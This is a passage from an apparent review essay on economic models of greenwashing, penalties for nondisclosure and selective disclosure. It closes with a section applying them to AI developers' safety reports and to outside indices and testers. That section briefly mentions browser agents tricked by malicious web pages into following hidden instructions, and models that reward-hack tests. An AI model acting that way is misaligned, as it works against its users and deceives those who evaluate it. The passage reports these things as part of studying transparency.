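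None of these studies separates the three. The controversy score in *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* covers 23 topics, regardless of who raised them, and the study does not measure lawsuits or political opposition. A survey or a count of companies that have stopped talking about their climate targets would have the same limitation. It could show that silence had increased, but this would support Lyon and Maxwell only if the cause was fear of exposure rather than dislike of the good news.

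### How the choice of rating changes the result

Researchers who lack certified records usually rely on commercial ratings of how well companies disclose. Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, tested how far the results depend on the choice of rating. Using 2023 data on 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities, they compared a disclosure rating for each company with its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue, relative to others in its sector. They counted a company as greenwashing if its disclosure ranked well above its emissions performance.

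They calculated the gap first with grades from CDP, a non-profit that sends companies a climate questionnaire and marks the answers, and then with an environmental score from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company. The two versions of the gap had a correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This overstates how far CDP and LSEG agree, because both versions use the same emissions figures. If the two disclosure ratings are about equally related to emissions, the spread of the gaps implies a correlation of roughly 0.26 between the ratings themselves.

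The conclusions also depended on which rating was used. With CDP grades, the strongest predictor of greenwashing was membership of a leading national share index, such as the FTSE 100 in London. Index members had a gap 0.78 standard deviations wider than other companies, which Kumar and Sieradzki attribute to pressure from investment funds that want high ratings. With LSEG scores, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

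Use of renewable energy predicted a smaller gap under both ratings (−0.31 with CDP and −0.26 with LSEG), and Kumar and Sieradzki regard this as their most reliable result. Part of this association may come from how the gap is calculated, because a company that buys renewable power has lower emissions, and both versions of the gap use the same emissions component.

A larger difficulty is that a gap between disclosure and performance is not the same thing as selective disclosure. A heavily polluting company that answers CDP's questionnaire in full could get a high grade for disclosure and a low mark for emissions, and so count as a greenwasher. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company that publishes its failures along with its successes is doing the opposite. The main measures also disagree about silence, the response that matters most for the model:

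| Study | What counts as a misleading record | How the study treats a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lyon | Reported cuts differ from actual cuts | Leaves it out |
| Marquis and Toffel | Published figures cover many indicators but little of the damage | Scores it zero, the same as full disclosure |
| *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* | Little external action for the amount of internal action | Gives it a low external score |
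| Kumar and Sieradzki, using CDP | Disclosure ranks above or below emissions performance | Gives it the lowest disclosure grade |

A clean company that stopped publishing would drop out of the first study, look blameless in the second and look too modest in the fourth. These studies could therefore find different effects for a campaign even if they all observed the same companies.

Bose and Bouraoui (2026) did without disclosure ratings. In *The Price of Greenwashing*, a preprint under review, they trained a machine-learning model to predict American companies' emissions from their finances, using government data for 2020 to 2023. They treat a company as suspect if it reports much less than predicted. Companies with larger shortfalls later had lower market values and profits, which Bose and Bouraoui take as proof that investors punish deception. Brendel and colleagues found that share prices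 fell 0.34% after campaigners' allegations, and if Bose and Bouraoui are right, P is larger than that suggests. But a company that has invested in cleaner equipment will also report less than predicted, even if its report is accurate, so a shortfall is not evidence of deception.

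## Later models: fines for silence, punishing investors and rival firms (2017 to 2026)

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, silent firms face no penalty, a firm's knowledge and performance are taken as given, there are no rival firms, and investors interpret silence correctly. Other economists have dropped one or another of these assumptions, mostly in models that were not about greenwashing.

The assumption that silence goes unpunished matters most, because it is why pressure makes some firms go quiet. Punishing silence too seems the obvious remedy, and the 2005 draft considered fines for it. Whether a penalty works depends on how a court or regulator calculates it and who gets the money.

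### Damages for withholding an estimate

*Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) adds a right to compensation for buyers to Dye's 1985 model, in which a seller who has no private estimate of an asset's value cannot prove that they have none. If the seller says nothing, a fact finder, such as an investor, a reporter or an auditor, investigates after the sale. With some probability the fact finder proves that the seller withheld an estimate, and the seller then owes the buyer damages. The fact finder never accuses a seller who had no estimate.

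The damages are a multiple of the overpayment, which is the price the buyer paid minus the price the asset would have sold for if the seller had disclosed the estimate. Dye found that sellers disclose less often when the multiple rises or when they are more likely to get caught.

He set out the reasons in a draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015). Suppose an asset sells for 45 if the seller stays silent, but the seller estimates that it is worth only 30, so silence gains the seller 15. If the chance of getting caught times the damages multiple is one half, the seller expects to pay 7.5 in damages and keep 37.5, which is still more than 30. Expected damages take away a fraction of the seller's gain from silence. As long as that fraction is below one, silence is profitable in exactly the cases where it would be without damages.

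Buyers will pay a silent seller more when damages are available, because they get the asset and possibly a claim for compensation. The prospect of damages doesn't scare sellers into disclosing, and the higher price leads some who would have disclosed to stay silent.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that half of all sellers know exactly what they are selling. Write k for expected damages as a fraction of the overpayment, and x for the price of an undisclosed asset as a fraction of 100. Informed sellers hide any value below x. For every informed seller there is one uninformed seller, whose asset is worth 1/2 on average. A share x of informed sellers hide their estimates, and their assets are worth x/2 on average, so buyers overpay them by x/2 and expect to get back k times that. What buyers pay for undisclosed assets must equal what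 they expect to receive:

x(1 + x) = 1/2 + x²/2 + kx²/2, which simplifies to (1 − k)x² + 2x − 1 = 0.

Without damages, an undisclosed asset sells for 41.4, so a seller whose asset is worth 43 discloses. When expected damages are half the overpayment, an undisclosed asset sells for 44.9, and the same seller stays silent, expecting to keep about 44 after damages.

The effect is perverse but not very large. In this example, the share of informed sellers who disclose falls from 59% to 55%, and approaches 50% as expected damages approach the full overpayment. Dye proves that when values follow a bell curve, informed sellers disclose more than half the time, whatever the damages.

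### Who gets the money

Dye's result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the overpayment and goes to the buyer. The same example shows what happens when either condition fails.

| Expected penalty for hiding an estimate | Who receives it | Informed sellers hide values below |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.4 |
| Half the overpayment | The buyer | 44.9 |
| Half the overpayment | The government | 41.4 |
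| A fixed 10 | The buyer | 34.2 |
| A fixed 10 | The government | 31.8 |

If the government keeps a proportional fine, buyers have no claim to the money and don't pay extra for the asset. The fine therefore doesn't affect disclosure until it exceeds the seller's whole gain, at which point every informed seller discloses. A fixed penalty increases disclosure because some sellers gain little by hiding an asset's value. If the asset is worth 40, for example, an expected penalty of 10 wipes out that gain. Disclosure increases even if the buyer receives the penalty, but by less than if the government keeps it.

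Lyon and Maxwell's penalty is closest to the last row. The amount a firm loses in a consumer boycott doesn't depend on how much investors overpaid, and investors don't receive it. Dye's result therefore gives no reason to expect that campaigners would get less disclosure if they also attacked silent companies. It applies better to shareholder lawsuits, where compensation depends on the loss. Even there it may overstate the problem, because Dye's seller no longer owns the asset and pays the damages himself. When a listed company pays damages, the shareholders who still own it bear the cost, so their claim for damages is worth less to them.

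Dye assumes that expected damages stay below the overpayment, which seems realistic for securities lawsuits, where he notes that investors usually recover only part of their losses. If expected damages were higher, hiding a bad estimate would cost more than it gained. (His formula would then also make sellers with good estimates stay silent, because it would give them negative damages, but no real court would pay a seller for hiding good news.)

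In an extension, Dye lets the seller spend money on improving the asset before learning what it is worth. Heavier damages make the seller spend more, because a better asset is less likely to produce a bad estimate that the seller would want to hide. Buyers could therefore end up with less information but better assets. Disclosure does not recover, because buyers expect the improvement and pay more for undisclosed assets.

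### News that arrives over time

In Dye's model, the seller decides once whether to disclose, but a listed company can receive news at any time between its compulsory reports, and investors get more suspicious the longer it says nothing. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) models this in continuous time, with private news reaching managers at random moments.

Managers can follow a "sparing" policy, withholding some bad news, or a "candid" one, publishing everything they learn. If investors expect a sparing policy, the share price drifts down during a silence because the company is increasingly likely to be withholding bad news. If they expect a candid policy, they infer from silence only that no news has arrived.

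Gietzmann and Ostaszewski found that as long as managers stick to a sparing policy, Dye's result holds and higher damages lead them to withhold more. But when damages are in a middle range, neither too low nor too high, an increase makes managers switch to a candid policy and disclose more. A court that raised damages slightly might therefore get less disclosure and conclude that damages don't work, when a larger increase would have increased it.

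In Dye's model, as in Lyon and Maxwell's, somebody has to find out what the firm knew before it can be penalised. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski doubt that courts can usually do so, and base damages on the share price instead. Suppose a company last reported a value of 100, the price drifts down to 90 during the silence that follows, and the compulsory report then reveals a value of 70. Investors had already allowed for the fall to 90, so shareholders can claim only for the further fall to 70. They receive only part of that, since nobody knows whether the managers had the bad news earlier.

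This replaces the audit with a formula. But a company that learned of its bad results only when it compiled the report would face the same claim as one that had withheld them for months, a problem Lyon and Maxwell's audit was meant to avoid.

Dye's result can also fail when managers stand to lose something that buyers don't receive. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski describe a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which managers who withhold news also lose a fixed amount of reputation. Managers then disclose very bad news, and if they fear that loss enough, higher damages no longer reduce disclosure. This agrees with the results for fixed penalties in the table above.

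Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also cite a 2005 study by Field, Lowry and Shu, which found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits were more likely to warn investors about poor earnings. It also found some evidence that early warnings reduced the risk. These findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Dye. But a lawsuit also takes up managers' time and harms their reputations, which does not compensate buyers, so the study does not isolate the effect of damages.

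### A legal duty to publish bad news

Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, modelled a regulator who requires firms to publish bad news but lets them withhold good news. A firm that knows its value is below a legal threshold must report it. If it stays silent and the regulator finds out, the firm must correct the record and pay a penalty to the authorities.

The penalty in Franke and Simons is again a multiple, ρ (rho), of the overvaluation. A firm that gets caught loses both the overvaluation and the penalty, which together are 1 + ρ times the overvaluation. It therefore gains from hiding bad news only if the chance of detection times (1 + ρ) is less than one. If the penalty equals the overvaluation (ρ = 1), the firm hides bad news when the chance of detection is below 50%.

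Franke and Simons assume that worse offences are easier to detect. The chance of detection is highest for a firm worth nothing and falls steadily to zero at the legal threshold. The worst firms therefore obey the law, while those just below the threshold break it. If A is the threshold and D the chance of catching a firm worth nothing, firms obey when their value is below

A × [1 − 1/((1 + ρ)D)].

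Suppose the threshold is 20, D is 60% and ρ is 1. Then only firms worth less than 3.3 obey. If the regulator raises the chance of detection, D, by half to 90%, firms worth up to 8.9 obey. If it raises the penalty by half instead, only firms worth up to 6.7 obey. Raising the chance of detection works better because it makes a firm more likely to lose both the overvaluation and the penalty, whereas a larger penalty increases only the second loss.

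This also implies that Lyon and Maxwell's activist would do better to spend a limited budget on investigations than on bigger boycotts, unless boycotts are much cheaper. In their model, the probability α and the penalty P matter only through their product, so a 10% increase in either has the same effect. But P has to include the fall in the share price when the truth comes out, which a bigger boycott doesn't increase. A 10% larger boycott therefore raises P by less than 10%, while investigations that are 10% more likely to succeed raise α by the full 10%.

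The duty also leads some firms that it doesn't cover to stop publishing. In the earlier example, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and half of all firms are informed, informed firms worth less than 41.4 stay silent when there is no duty. If the regulator perfectly enforces a duty to report any value below 20, the worst informed firms leave the silent group. The price of a silent firm then rises to 46.5, so informed firms worth between 41.4 and 46.5 stop publishing. The price of a silent firm also rose in Dye's model, but because buyers expected compensation.

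In this example, the duty still increases disclosure overall, since the share of informed firms that stay silent falls from 41.4% to 26.5%. With imperfect enforcement, Franke and Simons find numerically that a higher chance of detection reduces the number of firms that initially stay silent, but increases the number whose value is still unknown after the regulator has finished. This is because more firms obey from the start, which leaves fewer offenders for the regulator to expose, while more of the firms with respectable results say nothing.

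Franke and Simons conclude that stronger enforcement can make an economy less transparent but also makes prices more accurate on average. The silent firms are closer in value than before, so investors make smaller mistakes about them. This is another reason not to judge a policy by counting disclosures. Even if a few firms near the middle stop disclosing, investors can value firms more accurately overall because they no longer overvalue the worst ones.

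Franke and Simons note that if the regulator sometimes punished firms that were lawfully silent, more of those firms would publish voluntarily to protect themselves. By contrast, when an activist wrongly punishes firms for greenwashing because they published a lone success, as in the earlier example of firm B, staying silent is safer.

### When a firm can choose what to know

All these models assume that firms don't choose what they learn. But a firm that faces a fine for hiding bad results can also avoid the fine by not finding out about them.

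Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their own products before selling them. They found that sellers will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if the law requires disclosure.

Suppose a product is worth 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The seller doesn't know which, but can find out with a test that costs 1. Buyers cannot see whether the seller has run the test.

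Suppose the seller has no duty to disclose, and buyers pay 50 because they believe it has not tested. The seller can then test in secret, publish a good result and sell for 100, or hide a bad result and sell for 50. This earns 75 on average, or 74 after paying 1 for the test, which is more than the 50 it would earn without testing. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has a bad result and pay nothing. The seller then has to test and publish to sell anything, and earns 49 on average.

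Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish every result they have, and they obey. A silent seller can't be hiding anything, so buyers pay 50 for an untested product. A seller who tests gets 100 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 49 after paying 1 for the test, so it is better not to test. Buyers now learn nothing, even though the law was meant to inform them, and the seller is better off by 1, the cost of the test.

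The duty has this effect only if sellers believe that someone will enforce it. In the example, secret testing stops being profitable once the expected fine for hiding a bad result exceeds 48. If the expected fine is lower, a seller would still gain by testing secretly and hiding a bad result, as long as buyers believed it had not tested.

Lyon and Maxwell's activist does less harm in this respect, because a firm that learns of a failure can still escape punishment by saying nothing. Their 2005 draft combined fines for withheld failures with environmental management systems. Matthews and Postlewaite's result suggests why these systems might have to be compulsory, since a firm that expected a fine for every failure it knew about would have a reason not to install one.

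Matthews and Postlewaite also discussed laws that require testing. These would close the gap in the example, since a seller could no longer choose to stay ignorant. But they would leave the choice of test to the seller, who may pick a convenient one.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) examined that choice in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*. Their seller starts out uninformed, chooses and pays for a test, and then decides whether to disclose the result. The seller's choice of test and disclosure policy makes the asset worth as little as possible when the seller discloses nothing. The same principle determines the asset's price after nondisclosure in Dye's original model. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could make the market more efficient by raising the standard for a pass.

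### Investors who punish exaggeration

*Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) lets companies respond to punishment by improving their performance, which the 2011 model holds fixed. Investors cannot see how green a company is, so they rely on a score from a rating agency. They accept lower returns from companies with high scores, which makes a high score valuable.

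A company can raise its score by spending on real improvement or on communication. Communication raises the score immediately, but the effect fades as outsiders discover the company's real performance. Improvement lasts, but raises the score only as outsiders notice it. Outsiders find out in two ways. The agency continually moves the score towards the company's real performance, and from time to time a public controversy reveals part of the gap between the two. Investors remember the gaps revealed by controversies and demand a higher return from companies where these were large.

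Greenwashing here means that an accurately rated or overrated company communicates more than it improves. This definition is broader than Lyon and Maxwell's because the communication may be misleading in any way. The company need not be hiding a particular failure, and silence has no special role.

A company greenwashes at some point if

(cost of improvement / cost of communication) > (a + bλ) / δ.

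Here a is the speed at which the agency corrects the score, λ is how often controversies occur, b is the average share of the gap that each controversy reveals, and δ is the rate at which the company discounts the future. Suppose the agency corrects scores at a rate of 0.3 a year, controversies occur 0.4 times a year and reveal half the gap on average, and the company discounts the future at 10% a year. The right-hand side is then 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the company greenwashes if improvement costs more than five times as much as communication. If the truth came out twice as fast, the threshold would rise to ten times.

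The investors' penalty does not appear in the condition, however heavy it is, because it depends on the square of the revealed gap. A slight exaggeration therefore incurs almost no penalty. A penalty with a fixed component, like Lyon and Maxwell's P, might deter slight exaggerations too.

Although the penalty doesn't decide whether a company greenwashes, it does affect how much. Keep the same example, and let improvement cost ten times as much as communication. The formulas of Cartellier and colleagues then give these long-run averages, in points of the score, for one choice of the remaining settings:

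| Investors' penalty | Communication | Improvement | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Moderate | 10.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Ten times heavier | 9.2 | 9.1 | 0.3 |

Even a moderate penalty removes most of the overrating, though some remains however large the penalty is. Companies also make more real improvements, because the penalty makes communication a less attractive way to look green without reducing the total incentive to look green. The gain is small here because real improvement costs so much more than communication.

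When investors care more about the environment, companies improve more but also exaggerate more, because both raise the score. Cartellier and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 model by Chen, in which investors have less influence on companies as their preferences become greener. Chen's investors penalise all companies for greenwashing, which gives no company much reason to behave better than the rest. In Cartellier and colleagues' model, investors can single out the companies that a controversy has exposed.

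The truth can come out through the rating agency or through a controversy. When investors already punish exposed companies, speeding up the rating agency does little good, but more frequent or more thorough controversies help a great deal, because investors only punish what a controversy has revealed. As in Franke and Simons's model, detection has an advantage that a heavier penalty alone lacks.

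The paper's evidence supports only part of this. Cartellier and colleagues used monthly scores from the data provider Covalence for December 2015 to December 2022. They estimated that companies' environmental communication was favourable on average in 98.8% of months, and that companies communicated more after their scores fell. Both findings fit the model, but would also fit honest companies that announce real progress and try to repair an unfairly low score. Cartellier and colleagues acknowledge that greenwashing itself can't be observed.

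More seriously for the question of disclosure, companies in the model have no reason to fall silent. A company that communicates less exaggerates less, so its score moves closer to the truth. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, by contrast, a firm that stops publicising its success may leave investors with a worse idea of its record. The later model's optimistic result, that punishment cuts greenwashing and improves performance, depends on a rating agency that keeps correcting the score whether or not the company says anything.

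### Rivals

Cartellier and colleagues also considered investors who compare each company's score with the average. Companies then compete to outperform one another, but they improve, communicate and greenwash less, because a company that only has to beat its rivals gains less from a high score in itself. Rating agencies often adjust scores in this way, which Cartellier and colleagues warn may slow real improvement.

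*Greenwashing Under Competition* presents a game-theoretic model of two firms competing for customers. One values social responsibility for its own sake, and the other cares only about profit. Consumers prefer to buy from responsible firms but can't tell which firms are responsible, so they judge by visible good works and advertising. The profit-seeking firm can imitate its rival by paying for visible projects, which the paper calls action-based greenwashing, or for advertising, which it calls message-based greenwashing.

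The outcome depends on how strongly advertising sways consumers. If the effect is strong, the profit-seeking firm greenwashes. If it is moderate, the responsible firm spends extra on good works to make imitation too expensive. If it is weak, the two firms behave differently without this extra spending. The moderate case resembles the safe firm's expensive report in Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's model.

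Competition matters most when consumers can see little of what firms do. The profit-seeking firm then strongly prefers to greenwash. It succeeds if competition is weak, but if competition is intense, the responsible firm spends enough to prevent greenwashing. Where consumers can see more, stronger advertising can increase total spending on good works and make society better off, although greenwashing leaves consumers worse off.

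These results are consistent with the 2011 model because they concern a different kind of deception. A firm that pays for a real environmental project to win customers has done what it claims, and has misled them only about its motives. The responsible firm makes imitation expensive but never exposes the profit-seeking firm, which nobody punishes.

Rival firms can also check a company's products. They often understand a product better than a campaign group does, and they gain customers if a competitor gets into trouble. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, modelled firms that test one another's products for breaches of safety and environmental standards, hoping to get offending products blocked from sale. When a regulator tests products as well, competitors test less, and firms may make less effort to comply. The regulator can instead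 leave testing to competitors and only verify the evidence they bring. Plambeck and Taylor found that this works in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality.

Adding up the efforts of activists, regulators and rivals may give a misleading estimate of Lyon and Maxwell's α. If one group does less when another does more, the total may hardly change. Rivals, unlike activists, may also prefer to leave a misleading practice alone if they rely on it themselves.

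### Readers who trust silence

In nearly all of these models, investors or buyers draw the right conclusions from silence on average, but real people do not always do so. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, one player knew a fact and could disclose it to another. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports that the informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that how much they withheld depended strongly on what they believed about the other players. As the title indicates, people also tend to think too well of a seller who says nothing.

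*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have an undesirable effect. Some consumers know the effect is possible and others have never thought of it. The more unaware consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because these consumers don't hold silence against the firm and a disclosure would alert them to the problem.

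Naive readers of this kind would make Lyon and Maxwell's silence problem worse. Suppose investors value any activity a firm doesn't mention at the average for such activities, and never ask why the firm left it out. As before, a success is worth 100 and a failure nothing. The firm's activities succeed 60% of the time, and it learns half its outcomes before it reports. It now knows of one success and one failure, and the expected penalty for greenwashing is 70.

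The firm is worth 100 if it reports both outcomes. Investors who understand what silence implies would value it at about 86 if it said nothing, so it reports both. Naive investors would value it at 120 if it said nothing, so with them it stays silent. Reporting only the success would bring 90 (160 less the penalty of 70), which is less than it gets in either case.

With naive investors, any firm that expects to succeed more often than it fails would rather be silent than report a mixed record in full. The line between informed browns and uninformed greens moves from r = 1/(2 − θ) to r = 1/2. Better internal measurement no longer moves it, because naive investors don't consider how much the firm is likely to know. Firm B, which succeeds 90% of the time, would stop publicising its success once the expected penalty passed 10. In the earlier example, it began to hold back only at about 18. An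 activist could avoid some of this by first teaching investors to ask about silence, and only then punishing half-truths.

The table compares these models with the 2011 one. In three of them nobody punishes the firm, so the last column shows what affects disclosure or greenwashing instead.

| Model | Who punishes | What they punish | What a larger penalty does to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon and Maxwell (2011) | An activist | Publishing a success while hiding a failure | Informed browns disclose more, uninformed greens less |
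| Dye | A court, which compensates the buyer | Withholding an estimate | Reduces it, as long as expected damages are below the overpayment |
| Gietzmann and Ostaszewski | A court, or shareholders in a settlement | An unexpected price fall after a silence | Increases it within a certain range of damages, and can reduce it outside that range |
| Franke and Simons | A regulator, who keeps the penalty | Illegally withholding bad news | More firms report bad news, fewer volunteer good news |
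| Matthews and Postlewaite | Whoever enforces the duty to disclose | Withholding a test result | Can stop sellers from testing, which leaves nothing to disclose |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | Nobody | | No penalty: sellers choose simple pass-or-fail tests |
| Cartellier and colleagues | Investors | A gap between score and performance that a controversy reveals | Companies exaggerate less and improve more |
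| *Greenwashing Under Competition* | Nobody | | No penalty: greenwashing depends on advertising, transparency and competition |
| Plambeck and Taylor | A regulator, using rivals' evidence | Breaking a product standard | The model concerns compliance, which official testing can reduce |
| Li and colleagues | Nobody | | No penalty: disclosure becomes less likely as more consumers are unaware |

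## AI developers' safety documents and the outsiders who check them (2023 to 2026)

Most public evidence about the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests. Since 2023, academics and campaign groups have scored what the developers publish. These outsiders have no legal power, so they count as activists in Lyon and Maxwell's sense. But few of them carry out anything like the audit in Lyon and Maxwell's greenwashing model, because reading a document doesn't show what its publisher knew and left out.

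### What developers publish

A developer usually releases a system card with a new model, describing what the model can do, which risks the developer tested for and which safeguards it added. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the documents of seven developers. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini about 31, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro 17. DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1 contained no safety tests, and the institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3.

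Many of the tests are for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A "success" in the greenwashing models' sense is therefore often a finding that the AI model can't do something dangerous.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which state the level of risk at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Some publish risk reports, in which they argue that a particular model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's 25-page report on Claude Opus 4, for example, describes how someone might misuse the model to develop weapons, what the company did to prevent this, and its evidence that the safeguards work.

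### Why the transparency score fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the data and computing power that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

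The average transparency score across companies was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, points out that both the criteria and the companies had changed, so the 17-point fall may not mean that transparency collapsed.

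Most of the fall comes from changes in which companies the index scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for half of the fall. About three more points come from the departure of five companies that had scored well in 2024. The remaining six or so come from lower scores at the nine companies in both editions, of which seven fell and two rose. AI21 Labs fell slightly, to 66. These are the figures for the other eight.

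| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | The company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | The company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | The company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | The researchers |

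The scores of these eight companies fell by 5.75 points on average, and nearly all of the drop came from the two that stopped writing their own reports. A company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published, whereas researchers can use only what they find. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only a point or two on average. The gains at IBM and Writer slightly outweighed the losses at Meta and OpenAI, and the other three companies fell a little.

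The change in criteria is harder to allow for. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing any several capabilities, and now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, such as those that require a company to disclose its five largest data sources instead of all of them. To separate the effect of the new criteria from changes in the companies' behaviour, someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

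Some companies did become less open, whatever the criteria. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part, and the number submitting reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. The researchers scored some of the absent companies, but not Microsoft, Apple or Nvidia, which declined to take part.

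Companies left out much of this information for reasons other than hiding failures. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, and Google said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. Publishing such information has a cost of the kind in Verrecchia's model, which would keep a company quiet about good results as well as bad ones.

Only a few of the index's indicators cover risk, but they show a clear imbalance. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, while only four published risk tests when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model and that risk results may expose the company to lawsuits. A company can also fail the risk indicator despite publishing its tests. Google published detailed risk tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but too late for the indicator, which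 requires publication at release.

The index also differs from Lyon and Maxwell's activist in what it rewards. A company gets the same point for publishing a bad test result as for a good one, and nothing if it stays silent. On some indicators it can also earn the point by saying it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. That gives an uninformed company a reason to admit its ignorance, which the company in Dye's model had no way to prove.

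### Grading safety as well as disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how safely companies behave as well as how much they publish. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised it under 37 indicators and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute averaged their grades.

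Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta's grade had risen and those of OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. This comparison is more reliable than one between editions of the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. However, the two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, gave the experts new grounds for criticism.

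The experts had to rely mostly on public documents and a survey that only five of the companies answered, so they could give little credit to a company that does careful safety work but says nothing about it. The companies rank in almost the same order on information sharing as they do overall. This could mean that open companies are safer, or that the experts can only reward what they see. Two of the indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which is disclosure about a model.

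One of the index's main criticisms is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if risks grew too high. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio report, led with this finding. The greenwashing models deal with companies that withhold information, so they don't cover a company that openly rewrites a pledge. Rewriting a pledge is closer to the broken promises that Brendel and colleagues found among campaigners' complaints.

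### Agents without their own safety documents

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as filling in forms or buying tickets on a website. The AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, based on what was available at the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 198 of the 1,350 pieces, or 15%.

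The gaps were much larger for safety. Browser agents, which act on websites for their users, had no public information in 64% of the safety fields, compared with 43% for chat agents. Only four agents had their own system cards. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no results from outside testers.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, said developers often rely on the safety work done on the underlying model. But an agent can fail in ways the model alone can't, such as when a malicious web page tricks a browser agent into following hidden instructions. Staufer called the contrast between detailed capability claims and thin safety evidence "a weaker form of safety washing".

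In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, leaving these fields empty would be greenwashing only if the developer had found a problem with the agent and published just the good results. The fields would also be empty if the developer had tested the model thoroughly but never tested the agent.

### Outsiders who run their own tests

Some outsiders test the models directly. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

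Like the activist in Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's model, Gray Swan investigates whether the product is dangerous. It doesn't depend on what the developers choose to publish. A bad result doesn't show that the developer withheld a similar one, because the developer may have run a different test or none.

Outside testers also see less than developers do. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that companies most often release models through interfaces that limit what users can do, and rarely share their training code. An outsider can send such a model questions but may not be able to remove its safeguards, study its training or repeat the developer's tests.

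### Which gaps hide a known failure

The indices record what is missing but not why, so none of them can show whether a developer knew of a failure when it published its good news. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, however, distinguishes developers that reported a test without its results from those that reported no test.

In its model card for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta says it tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks, but it gives no figures. Meta presumably had results, so it can't claim not to know them, though they may have been reassuring. Meta reported no tests of the model's ability to do AI research or to deceive its users, and an outsider can't tell whether it ran any.

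DeepSeek and xAI reported no results on dangerous capabilities for the models in the comparison, so even if they knew of failures, their silence would be nondisclosure rather than greenwashing.

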